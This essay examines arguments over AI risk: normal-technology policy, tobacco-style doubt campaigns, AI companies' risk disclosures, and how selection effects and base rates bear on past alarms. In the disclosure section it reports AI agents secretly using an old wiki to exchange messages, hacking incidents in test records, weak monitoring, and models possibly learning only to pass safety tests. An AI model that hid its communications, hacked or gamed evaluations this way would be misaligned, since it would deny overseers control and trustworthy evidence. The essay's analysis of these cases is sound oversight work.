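Narayanan and Kapoor believe that if AI is a normal technology, policies meant to stop a superintelligence would make the world more dangerous. They particularly oppose "nonproliferation", by which they mean limiting powerful AI to a few developers through licences, export controls or bans on open models (models that anyone can download and modify). The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they expect governments could enforce such limits only with increasingly harsh measures.

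Even if the limits worked, they would create a single point of failure. When most of the world's computers ran Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, one malicious program could spread through nearly all of them. If every hospital and bank relied on the same two or three AI models, a fault in one could do similar damage. The few companies that owned the models would also be extremely powerful. The two authors worry more about people using AI to exploit or control others than about AI acting on its own.

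They recommend resilience instead, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict in detail. Some of their proposals would help whichever camp is right, but others put the camps in conflict, as the table shows.

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems | Helps | Helps |
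| Open models and more competition | Gives defenders better tools and spreads power | Could make a dangerous AI impossible to recall |
| Restricting powerful AI to a few developers | Concentrates power and creates single points of failure | Could make dangerous AI easier to monitor |

The policies in the first row made it possible for Narayanan and Kapoor to plan a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a compromise would work on the remaining policies. They suggest that governments cautiously encourage open models and competition for now, while preparing to change course if the evidence changes.

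Advocates would reply, as they do about delay, that people can recover from too much caution but not from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this comparison because they think nobody can put meaningful probabilities on the outcomes. They also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This second argument is stronger against a ban on research than against compulsory safety tests, which many industries already accept.

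They distrust the probabilities because they see "no useful reference class" for AI risk. They can consistently say this while relying heavily on electricity and cars if the past shows how people usually adopt technologies but not how likely an unprecedented disaster is. But then the history of electricity can't show that such a disaster is unlikely.

Narayanan and Kapoor do expect serious harms. They mention job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, and recall the harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution. Manheim could reply that such a transition is alarming enough. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they wrote the essay partly to direct attention to these harms.

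### How the tobacco industry used doubt

In the normal-technology argument, companies are mostly businesses that respond to incentives, and regulators can change those incentives once they know what is wrong. The history of tobacco shows how an industry can prevent such changes for decades.

In 1950 large studies in Britain and the United States found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other people to have smoked heavily. Richard Doll, who later studied asbestos workers, co-wrote the British study. In 1953 American researchers painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice, and 44 percent of them developed cancer. Newspapers and magazines reported the result widely, and tobacco shares fell.

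That December the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Kayser-Bril (2026), a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, writes in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that they decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly. On the advice of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, they set up a research committee. In January 1954 they announced it in an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health before every other consideration in their business.

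The committee paid for a good deal of respectable science, but much of it was about the general biology of cancer rather than whether cigarettes caused it. The research allowed the companies to say for decades that scientists were still looking into the matter, and gave them experts who could truthfully testify that some questions were open. A cigarette company executive described the method in a 1969 memo, writing that "doubt is our product".

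The industry's own scientists were much less doubtful in private. Early in 1953, a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds reviewed the research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. British tobacco scientists toured American companies and laboratories in 1958 and found that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused the disease. American cigarette sales still kept rising until the early 1980s. Most of the internal documents became public only in the 1990s, through leaks and lawsuits, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century.

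The makers of leaded petrol had also demanded proof of harm while funding the research that might have provided it. The tobacco case is worse because independent studies already existed when the companies started asking for more, and the companies' own staff found those studies convincing.

### Talk of future danger as a distraction

Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies play up a future harm to make present ones look small, reversing the tobacco industry's strategy of playing down a present harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril notes that not even the nuclear industry tried this, since it always minimised the risk of a catastrophe.

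Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Until 2023, policymakers who discussed "AI risks" meant documented problems such as discrimination, and the European Union was negotiating an AI Act that would be expensive for the industry. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful models, to avoid losing control of civilisation, but none of the executives who signed it paused. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated its words in a speech and then praised the voluntary rules that companies had helped to write in the United States. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim that the executives plotted this in secret, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and used it.

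This explains some of the executives' behaviour fairly well, especially that of Musk, who was setting up a new AI company at about the time he signed the letter, but it doesn't explain the fear itself well. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence long before there was an AI industry to protect, and Bengio has no AI company's sales to defend. The AI Act still passed in 2024, with additional duties for developers of the most powerful general models. Kayser-Bril says that von der Leyen pushed to weaken it a few months after the speech, but the Commission's main proposal to loosen the act came more than two years later, in November 2025, and its stated aim was to reduce the burden on business.

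The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This weakens the simplest version of the distraction argument, but it doesn't refute Kayser-Bril, because politicians and lobbyists may react differently from the public.

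Even if Kayser-Bril is right about the motive, that would only make an AI executive's warning poor evidence of danger, just as an executive's reassurance is poor evidence of safety. Readers would have to rely on people with no commercial interest in AI, who disagree about how dangerous it is.

Kayser-Bril regards the warnings about AI as a new version of the tobacco industry's trick, but Amodei presents them as the way to avoid repeating it. In a November 2025 interview with the American television programme *60 Minutes*, he said he talks so much about the dangers of AI because the industry could otherwise end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them or prevent them.

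Both pay too much attention to whether executives talk about danger in general. The tobacco companies deceived people about specific things that they knew and their customers did not. A company could warn constantly about extinction and still keep quiet about a specific failure in its own laboratory.

### What AI companies know and do not publish

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its own models, including unflattering details. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several in the August 2026 edition, including a case of unmonitored and unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources, and a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A cigarette company in the 1950s seems unlikely to have published anything similar.

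METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed an internal version of Anthropic's risk report that contains more than the public has seen. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR wrote that their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

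The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Jurkovic and colleagues inferred from them that the company's monitoring of its AI was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the closest the review comes to the tobacco pattern, because someone who read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring. The difference is that Anthropic showed the examples to outsiders and, although it had the right to veto or redact the review, allowed the criticism to appear without redactions.

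The company was less open about how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though it let them state their main conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a sensible concern for anyone who fears a race, but a company with valuable trade secrets would also want the redactions, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

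One difference between the public and private versions became known. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate but left out most of the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but says the models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

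Some failures to disclose come from ignorance. Anthropic announced three of its hacking incidents in July 2026, after searching about 141,000 test records. It found the January incident only because it was collecting further records to share with METR, and it then searched about 481 million. Other cases look worse. Moody (2026) reports on the technology site Techdirt that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, and that OpenAI seems to have known for many months before it told anyone. Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the Claude incidents were best understood as the result of a faulty set-up, not evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, and Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled it better.

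In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies report good results on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. The tobacco companies hid an answer that independent scientists had already found, whereas AI companies may not have an answer to the largest question about AI. This makes it more important that outsiders can examine the raw evidence.

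METR gets its access by agreement, which a company could end if it disliked METR's findings. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can demand documents by law. Its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public in September 2026. Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the companies were facing scrutiny at the time over security incidents they had not previously disclosed. In October the agency confirmed to CBS News that it had subpoenaed both companies.

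Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) gives details that Axios obtained from a person familiar with the investigation. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Marketing materials are relevant because the FTC is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, which it could find by comparing what a company told its customers with what its staff told one another. The same person said the FTC also planned to make top AI executives testify about their products.

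The FTC may conclude that neither company misled anyone. If the companies hoped that talk of future danger would keep regulators from examining their present conduct, it has not worked in this case. Lawyers and whistleblowers took about forty years to make the tobacco industry's files public, while the FTC requested the AI companies' files within four years of ChatGPT's release. The public may still not see them soon, because the agency normally keeps such documents confidential unless a case goes to court.

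## Whether the examples are a fair sample

Advocates who cite leaded petrol and sceptics who cite Paul Ehrlich mostly have their facts right. They disagree about how much such examples prove, and that depends on how each side chose them. History contains so many missed harms and false alarms that anyone looking for either can compile a long list.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the way people gather examples favours one kind of outcome. Suppose someone can't decide whether 90 percent or only 50 percent of past alarms were false. This person picks ten alarms at random, and all ten turn out to have been false. That result is about 357 times as probable if the true figure is 90 percent (0.9¹⁰ ÷ 0.5¹⁰), which should nearly settle the question. Now suppose a sceptic chose the same ten alarms because they were false. The sceptic could easily have found ten false alarms whichever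 figure was right, so these examples don't help decide between the two.

### The coffee argument

Scott Alexander wrote an essay about this kind of argument in 2024, after reading a Twitter thread about old fears of coffee. The thread's moral was that coffee turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too. Alexander called this argument a "coffeepocalypse". He had often met versions of it about overpopulation or global cooling, and he always asked how anyone knew that AI wasn't more like the fears that had come true.

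Alexander considers two better arguments that people might mean. The first is that most technologies don't go wrong, but people use the same argument about overpopulation, which isn't a technology. The second is that prophets of doom are always wrong, but the overpopulation scare predicted mass death, not the death of everyone, and mass death has happened often enough, as in the Black Death and the Second World War. Neither argument explains why coffee is relevant. He parodies the reasoning with the argument that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish.

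Alexander then finds the same fault in an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also warns about AI risk, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms in September 1933, and how Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. Alexander had enjoyed the story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. He now admits that it has the same form as the coffee argument, since both use one mistaken prediction to cast doubt on a different prediction.

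Alexander writes that a single example, like either story, can refute someone who is absolutely certain, but that few people are. It can also remind readers of all the similar cases they know. But readers also know plenty of opposite cases, such as tobacco and the painkiller OxyContin, so the reminder is useful only if somebody has shown which kind is more common. Alexander thinks nobody has shown this and perhaps nobody could, and he concedes that insisting on it would rule out most public debate.

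His last attempt compares the coffee story to the claim that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. The tanks are slight evidence if a commentator came across them by chance, but almost none if the commentator searched a hundred aspects of warfare for one that favoured Russia. By the same reasoning, the coffee story would deserve a little weight if it came from an unbiased survey of past fears, but it did not come from one.

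Alexander is slightly too hard on Russell. The two stories have the same form, but Russell concludes only that experts who call something impossible may be wrong, and one or two good cases are enough to make that worth remembering. Concluding that AI is safe would require a count of past cases, not just one or two examples.

### Alarms that drop off the list

LeCun and Andreessen argue from longer lists, which include writing, the printing press, trains and computers. Critics reply that the lists suffer from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that survived. Everything on the lists is now in everyday use, and passenger airships, which were abandoned, are missing. People who thought airships too dangerous were right. The British R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people, the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, and airlines gave airships up.

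A list of mistaken alarms leaves out every alarm that proved right, so it can't show that people overestimate the dangers of new technology in general. It shows only that they overestimate the dangers of technology that turned out to be safe. That is true by definition, and it applies to AI only if AI will turn out to be safe, which is what the argument was supposed to show. In Toronto LeCun recommended the Pessimists Archive, which collects old newspaper clippings about fears that now look absurd. Because the archive selects for such fears, nobody could use it to work out how often fears are wrong, just as nobody could work out how often aeroplanes crash from crash reports alone.

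A sceptic can answer that many of these technologies were dangerous at first and that engineers made them safe. This argument is better, but it relies on people's ability to correct mistakes and would work just as well if most of the early alarms had been true.

The same objection applies to advocates. In 1976 the *New Yorker* writer Paul Brodeur warned that radio, television and radar had raised microwave radiation in New York to 100 million times its natural level, and he blamed microwaves for cataracts and cancer. *Imaginary Hazards, Imaginary Cures*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts that most studies found little evidence of harm. An advocate's list of dangers that people wrongly ignored would leave out that warning. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* also covers only missed harms, so it doesn't show how often similar warnings turned out to be wrong.

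### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out by searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases in which somebody had accused a government of regulating needlessly. They checked each one against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then by national agencies, and read journal articles where neither existed. The count first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

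A case counted as genuine if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified. The table counts the verdicts in the list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
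| No regulator had acted | 11 | The MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine regulatory false positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The swine flu case began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and experts believed that a new flu strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee hardly discussed this. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because vaccinated people seemed more likely to develop Guillain-Barré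 syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Officials had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. The flu never came back. The government spent more than $100 million on the programme and probably about as much again on lawsuits.

The other three were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, long delays in approving food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 because of fears about a crop disease. Saccharin did cause bladder cancer in rats, but by a mechanism that seems irrelevant to people. A government can still act sensibly on an alarm that later proves false. Hansen and Tickner doubt that officials could have known that about saccharin at the time, and they don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong either.

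They conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed harms. One part of their evidence is strong. Most of the 88 supposed false alarms came from writers trying to show that governments overreact, yet about a third were real dangers, including damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

The count gives much less support to the idea that false alarms are rare. Hansen and Tickner asked how often governments had regulated a harmless activity, not how often people had raised a false alarm. The MMR scare doesn't count, because frightened parents refused the vaccine for their children but no government restricted it. The Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, complained on the business site Cambridge Network that this definition excludes most environmental campaigns. (The group also mistakenly said that the list treats the MMR question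 as unsettled.) But not all of those eleven cases were false alarms. One was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections and killed some of the women who used it.

Hansen and Tickner also required more evidence of safety than of danger. They could call a risk real if there was a hazard and people were exposed to it, but they needed strong evidence that there was no risk to call it a false positive. Such evidence is hard to get. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the original study labelled many uncertain risks as real without any demonstrated harm, for example on the grounds that no safe dose was known. Cox argues that even a risk that doesn't exist could be called real under those criteria.

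Some of the unsettled cases look more settled now. In 2002, the reviewer of a sceptical book in Issues in Science and Technology already considered the question of whether mobile phones cause cancer closed, because microwaves carry too little energy to break bonds in DNA. In 2024, a review of studies of phone users, commissioned by the World Health Organization, found no link with brain cancer.

These choices affect how many of the alarms count as false. Excluding the 13 cases about trade-offs and partial risks leaves 75 alarms. If all eleven unregulated alarms are counted as false along with the four genuine cases, the total would be 15 false alarms (20 percent) if every unsettled risk turned out to be real, and 47 (63 percent) if every one turned out to be imaginary.

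Even a figure in the middle of that range would describe only the alarms that a few critics chose to attack. Hansen and Tickner cite the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* for 28 of the 88. Another main source was the Steven Milloy book discussed in the 2002 review, which saw a libertarian agenda in his choice of targets. More careful critics might have picked better examples. No one sifted a list of alleged missed harms as strictly, so there is nothing to compare the four cases with. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that regulators set out to avoid false positives and act slowly. If so, their result partly reflects how rarely regulators act quickly on any alarm, whether true or false.

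### A count that starts from the alarms

A fairer method is to collect alarms first and find out afterwards which were true. The sociologist Allan Mazur did roughly this in a 2004 book, which Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* summarises. He took 31 public health alarms, raised between 1948 and 1971, from an earlier collection by Edward Lawless. With about thirty years of hindsight, he judged 18 to be true and 13 false.

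That makes 42 percent of them false, which doesn't fit either camp's rhetoric. But Lawless's collection was not a random sample. His team found more than 200 episodes in the news and chose 45 to study in detail. They meant these to be representative but followed no fixed rule in choosing them. They also mostly left out workplace dangers, so the collection would miss much of the history of asbestos.

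The verdicts can also be disputed. In 1959, the US health secretary announced that some cranberries contained a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. Mazur counts this as a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner, who cite Mazur's book as one of their sources for the case, call it unsettled.

Mazur also looked for signs that people could have used at the time to judge which warnings were true. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The amount of hype did not help distinguish true warnings from false ones. These tendencies have many exceptions, and Resources mentions Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* as a journalist and citizen.

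Sceptics have looked for such signs too. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, a video reply by Collins and Collins, compares accurate predictions of doom with inaccurate ones and stresses that a legitimate concern comes with something people can do about it. Asking a campaigner what can be done is useful, but the answer is a poor test of whether a danger is real, since smallpox was deadly long before anyone could prevent it.

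### Warnings that people heeded

A warning can look false afterwards if people acted on it and removed the danger. In the late nineteenth century New Yorkers feared the tangle of electric wires above their streets. The wires killed people, including a lineman named John Feeks, who died in 1889 in full view of a crowd. His body hung in the wires for most of an hour. The city had the worst wires cut down and moved more of them underground. Because this removed the danger, the fear can now look like a comical panic about electricity.

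Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, is the hardest case to classify as a true or false alarm. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. Some people expected power cuts, bank failures, plane crashes or accidental missile launches. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the day passed almost without incident. According to edie, the European Environment Agency considered examining Y2K as a possible false positive, but Hansen and Tickner's list, which covers only health and the environment, doesn't include it.

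There is good evidence that the Y2K bug was real. Some card machines in British shops stopped working in the last days of 1999 because they checked dates a few days ahead. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received incorrect results about their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Programmers had missed these systems but had been fixing others for years before the public heard about the problem. Russian and American officers spent New Year's Eve together at a centre in Colorado in case either side's early-warning system falsely reported an attack.

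Italy and Russia spent much less than the United States on Y2K repairs, and many small businesses did nothing, yet few of them had serious trouble. If the repairs had averted a collapse, one would expect at least a partial collapse in places that skipped them. But some of them may have benefited from other people's work, since small firms that used ordinary commercial software got the manufacturer's repairs with their next update. Countries with fewer computers also had less to go wrong.

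The Y2K warning seems best treated as two predictions. The first, that many programs would mishandle dates, was true, and people prevented most of the damage. The second, that civilisation would be disrupted, was probably false, because the systems left unrepaired failed in small ways that people could fix within days. Counting Y2K as a single example for either side ignores one of these predictions.

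### Fears that came true in their own terms

Other fears look silly today because people stopped minding the result. In the October 2025 post *The Doomers Were Right*, the blogger algon33 takes the usual examples of foolish panic and points out that much of what people feared did happen. Books made people worse at reciting epic poems from memory, and machines put textile workers out of work.

The post gives no evidence for its examples, and they vary in quality. The textile example is sound, because Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom weavers around 1820 and fewer than 50,000 by 1850. The claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works is much too strong.

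Coffee falls somewhere in between. In December 1675 King Charles II announced a ban on coffee houses, which he said had produced "very evil and dangerous effects", as quoted by HumanProgress, a website about improvements in living standards. He dropped the ban within days. Thirteen years later his brother James II lost the throne in a revolution partly organised in coffee houses, and in July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café two days before they stormed the Bastille. The conspirators could presumably have met in taverns instead, but a king had some reason to fear coffee houses.

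The friar Filippo de Strata also had his facts right when he begged the Doge of Venice to ban printing, complaining that cheap books let young girls read Ovid's erotic verse. Girls went on reading it, as Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* notes, and hardly anyone now regrets it.

These people predicted an effect correctly, but later generations judged it harmless or outweighed by the benefits. algon33 agrees that the benefits were larger than the harms, but adds that our ancestors might disagree. Calling such a fear a false alarm therefore means siding with later generations, which is often reasonable, though the handloom weavers would have had a good case against it.

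For AI, this affects some warnings more than others. People may eventually stop minding if chatbots make students worse at writing essays, but nobody would be left to accept human extinction. Old fears that came true harmlessly are therefore a poor guide to extinction, the main outcome advocates fear, whichever side cites them.

### How both slogans can be true

Sceptics often say that most alarms are false, and advocates that most disasters came with a warning. Both can be true. Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 technologies are seriously harmful, and people raise alarms over 80 percent of the harmful ones and 40 percent of the harmless ones. Then 360 of the 440 alarms are false, even though most of the harmful technologies drew a warning. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

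| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

Of the 440 alarms, 360 are false, or 82 percent, so the sceptics' slogan is true. The advocates' slogan is also true, since 80 of the 100 harmful technologies came with a warning. Alarms are still informative, because an alarm raises the chance that a technology is harmful from 10 percent to 18 percent, while the absence of one lowers it to under 4 percent. Either side could fill a book with accurate examples, the sceptics from the 360 false alarms and the advocates from the 80 true ones.

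Someone who dismissed every alarm in this example would be right 82 percent of the time. *Rock is Strong*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), discusses a security guard, invented by Alexander, who relies on a similar rule in a building that thieves almost never bother with. Whenever he hears a noise, it turns out to be the wind. He could stop checking and hardly ever be wrong, but he would miss the robbery that the owner hired him to prevent.

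In this example, people raise alarms twice as often over harmful technologies as over harmless ones, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of two. It doubles the odds of harm from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9. If people also raised alarms over 80 percent of the harmless technologies, an alarm would leave the chance of harm at 10 percent. If they raised alarms over only 5 percent of the harmless ones, an alarm would raise the chance to 64 percent.

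Measuring that ratio would require a count of the 540 harmless technologies that never frightened anyone, and nobody keeps such records. Mazur's study and Hansen and Tickner's both started from alarms, so their counts leave these technologies out. This wouldn't matter for a new alarm much like those of the 1950s and 1960s, because 58 percent of the warnings Mazur studied proved true, and that figure could serve directly as a starting estimate. But for a technology unlike the ones Mazur studied, people have to start with their own estimate of the danger and decide how far an alarm should change it, and they can't work that out from these lists.

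## What base rate the past gives, and whether AI belongs to it

No technology has yet caused human extinction, so sceptics can fairly ask why AI should be the first. This record doesn't depend on which warnings someone chose to collect, as a list of true and false alarms does. How much it should reassure us depends on how many technologies humanity has survived and how closely they resemble AI.

### What a record of zero can show

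Suppose every new technology has the same unknown chance, *p*, of causing human extinction, and what happens with one has no effect on the others. The chance of getting through *n* technologies without an extinction is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would have made the actual record less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they would keep makes it exactly 5 percent likely:

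(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, this is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects. If 1,500 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the researchers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 patient in 500 will have it.

An upper limit isn't a best guess. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for that in the eighteenth century. It treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, and then weights each value by how probable it makes the record. The weighted average is the estimate for the next case (both integrals run from 0 to 1):

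∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

Either formula requires a count of technologies. In a 2005 book, the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 "general-purpose technologies", which spread through most of the economy and make many other inventions possible. Their list runs from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Other scholars recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution, while a historian of everyday objects could easily list a thousand inventions.

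| Cases counted | Number | Upper limit for the next one | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine, electricity, information technology | 3 | 63% | 20% |
| General-purpose technologies in the 2005 book | 24 | 11.7% | 3.8% |
| Inventions of all kinds | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The same clean record can therefore give a best guess of 20 percent or of 0.1 percent, and there is no natural way to choose between the counts. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey admit in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that these technologies differ from others by "a matter of degree". By their criteria, the computer clearly didn't qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but people can argue about when it crossed the line. They also count the laser, which was not among the original 24. In *Economic Transformations*, a review of the book, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006)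 asks why the list includes the wheel but not the pulley, the lever or the ball-bearing. Adding all three would lower Laplace's estimate from 3.8 to 3.4 percent, although they have nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous.

The range of estimates is even wider if we count something other than inventions. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Laplace's rule to estimate the risk over the next century. If *n* trials have passed without an extinction and the next century brings *m* more, the chance of at least one extinction is *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1), so the estimate depends on what counts as a trial.

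| One trial is | Chance of extinction in the next century |
|---|---|
| A year, counting from the start of farming | 1% |
| A year, counting only the last 250 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life, counting from 1750 | 62% |
| A billion dollars of economic output, counting from 1750 | 90% |

The last figure is so high because the post projects that the world will produce nearly ten times as much in the next century as it has since 1750. The post warns against taking any of these numbers literally. It concludes more modestly that if most technological progress still lies ahead, a harmless past can't justify much confidence about the future.

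Laplace's starting assumption also affects the result. With no earlier cases to count, his formula gives the first technology ever invented a 50 percent chance of wiping out humanity. A reader of the post suggested allowing for the possibility that no technology could ever do this. Giving that possibility even odds at the start, and otherwise following Laplace, lowers the estimate based on the 24 technologies from 3.8 percent to about 0.15 percent.

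The most serious problem is that both formulas assume the cases are alike. The wheel could not have wiped out humanity, so counting it as a technology that humanity survived is like testing a drug on 24 people and giving most of them water. The list also leaves out nuclear weapons, because they have few uses, and includes biotechnology and nanotechnology, whose worst effects may not have happened yet.

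Theory can't easily make up for the missing data. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* points out that the risk of extinction tends to come from interactions between social, environmental and economic systems, which are hard to model.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have drawn a great many balls, mostly white, and no black one yet. Bostrom credits this to luck rather than careful policy, writing, "We have just been lucky." People also can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent anything.

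Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated window panes, but somebody would have leaked the secret or rediscovered it. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would then have destroyed many cities.

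Before physicists understood fission, they couldn't have known that nuclear weapons would be hard to make. The materials are the obstacle, not the energy. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of TNT would cost only about $50,000 to buy as electricity.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless certain conditions change. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than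 50 percent in world economic output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

The difficulty of making plutonium is a fact of physics and was never going to turn out differently. People were "lucky" only in the sense that they went ahead without knowing. Their survival is therefore a poor argument for their good judgement, but their ignorance doesn't show how many black balls are in the urn. A long run of white and grey balls is still some evidence that black ones are rare.

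The past record would be weaker evidence if people now search for new technologies differently, as Nielsen argues. Water molecules have been colliding for billions of years without forming an exotic ice that freezes the oceans. That is only limited reassurance, because random collisions have produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements. Someone who understood water deeply and wanted to find a dangerous arrangement would know where to look. Dangerous weapons usually come from deliberate searches like this, and an AI that greatly sped up science could make them much faster.

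Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's idea the "Friendly World Hypothesis" and says he implicitly believed it for most of his life. On that view, governments should ban harmful products such as leaded petrol and asbestos but leave the basic research behind them alone. This policy has been sensible as long as people could survive the harmful products and then ban them.

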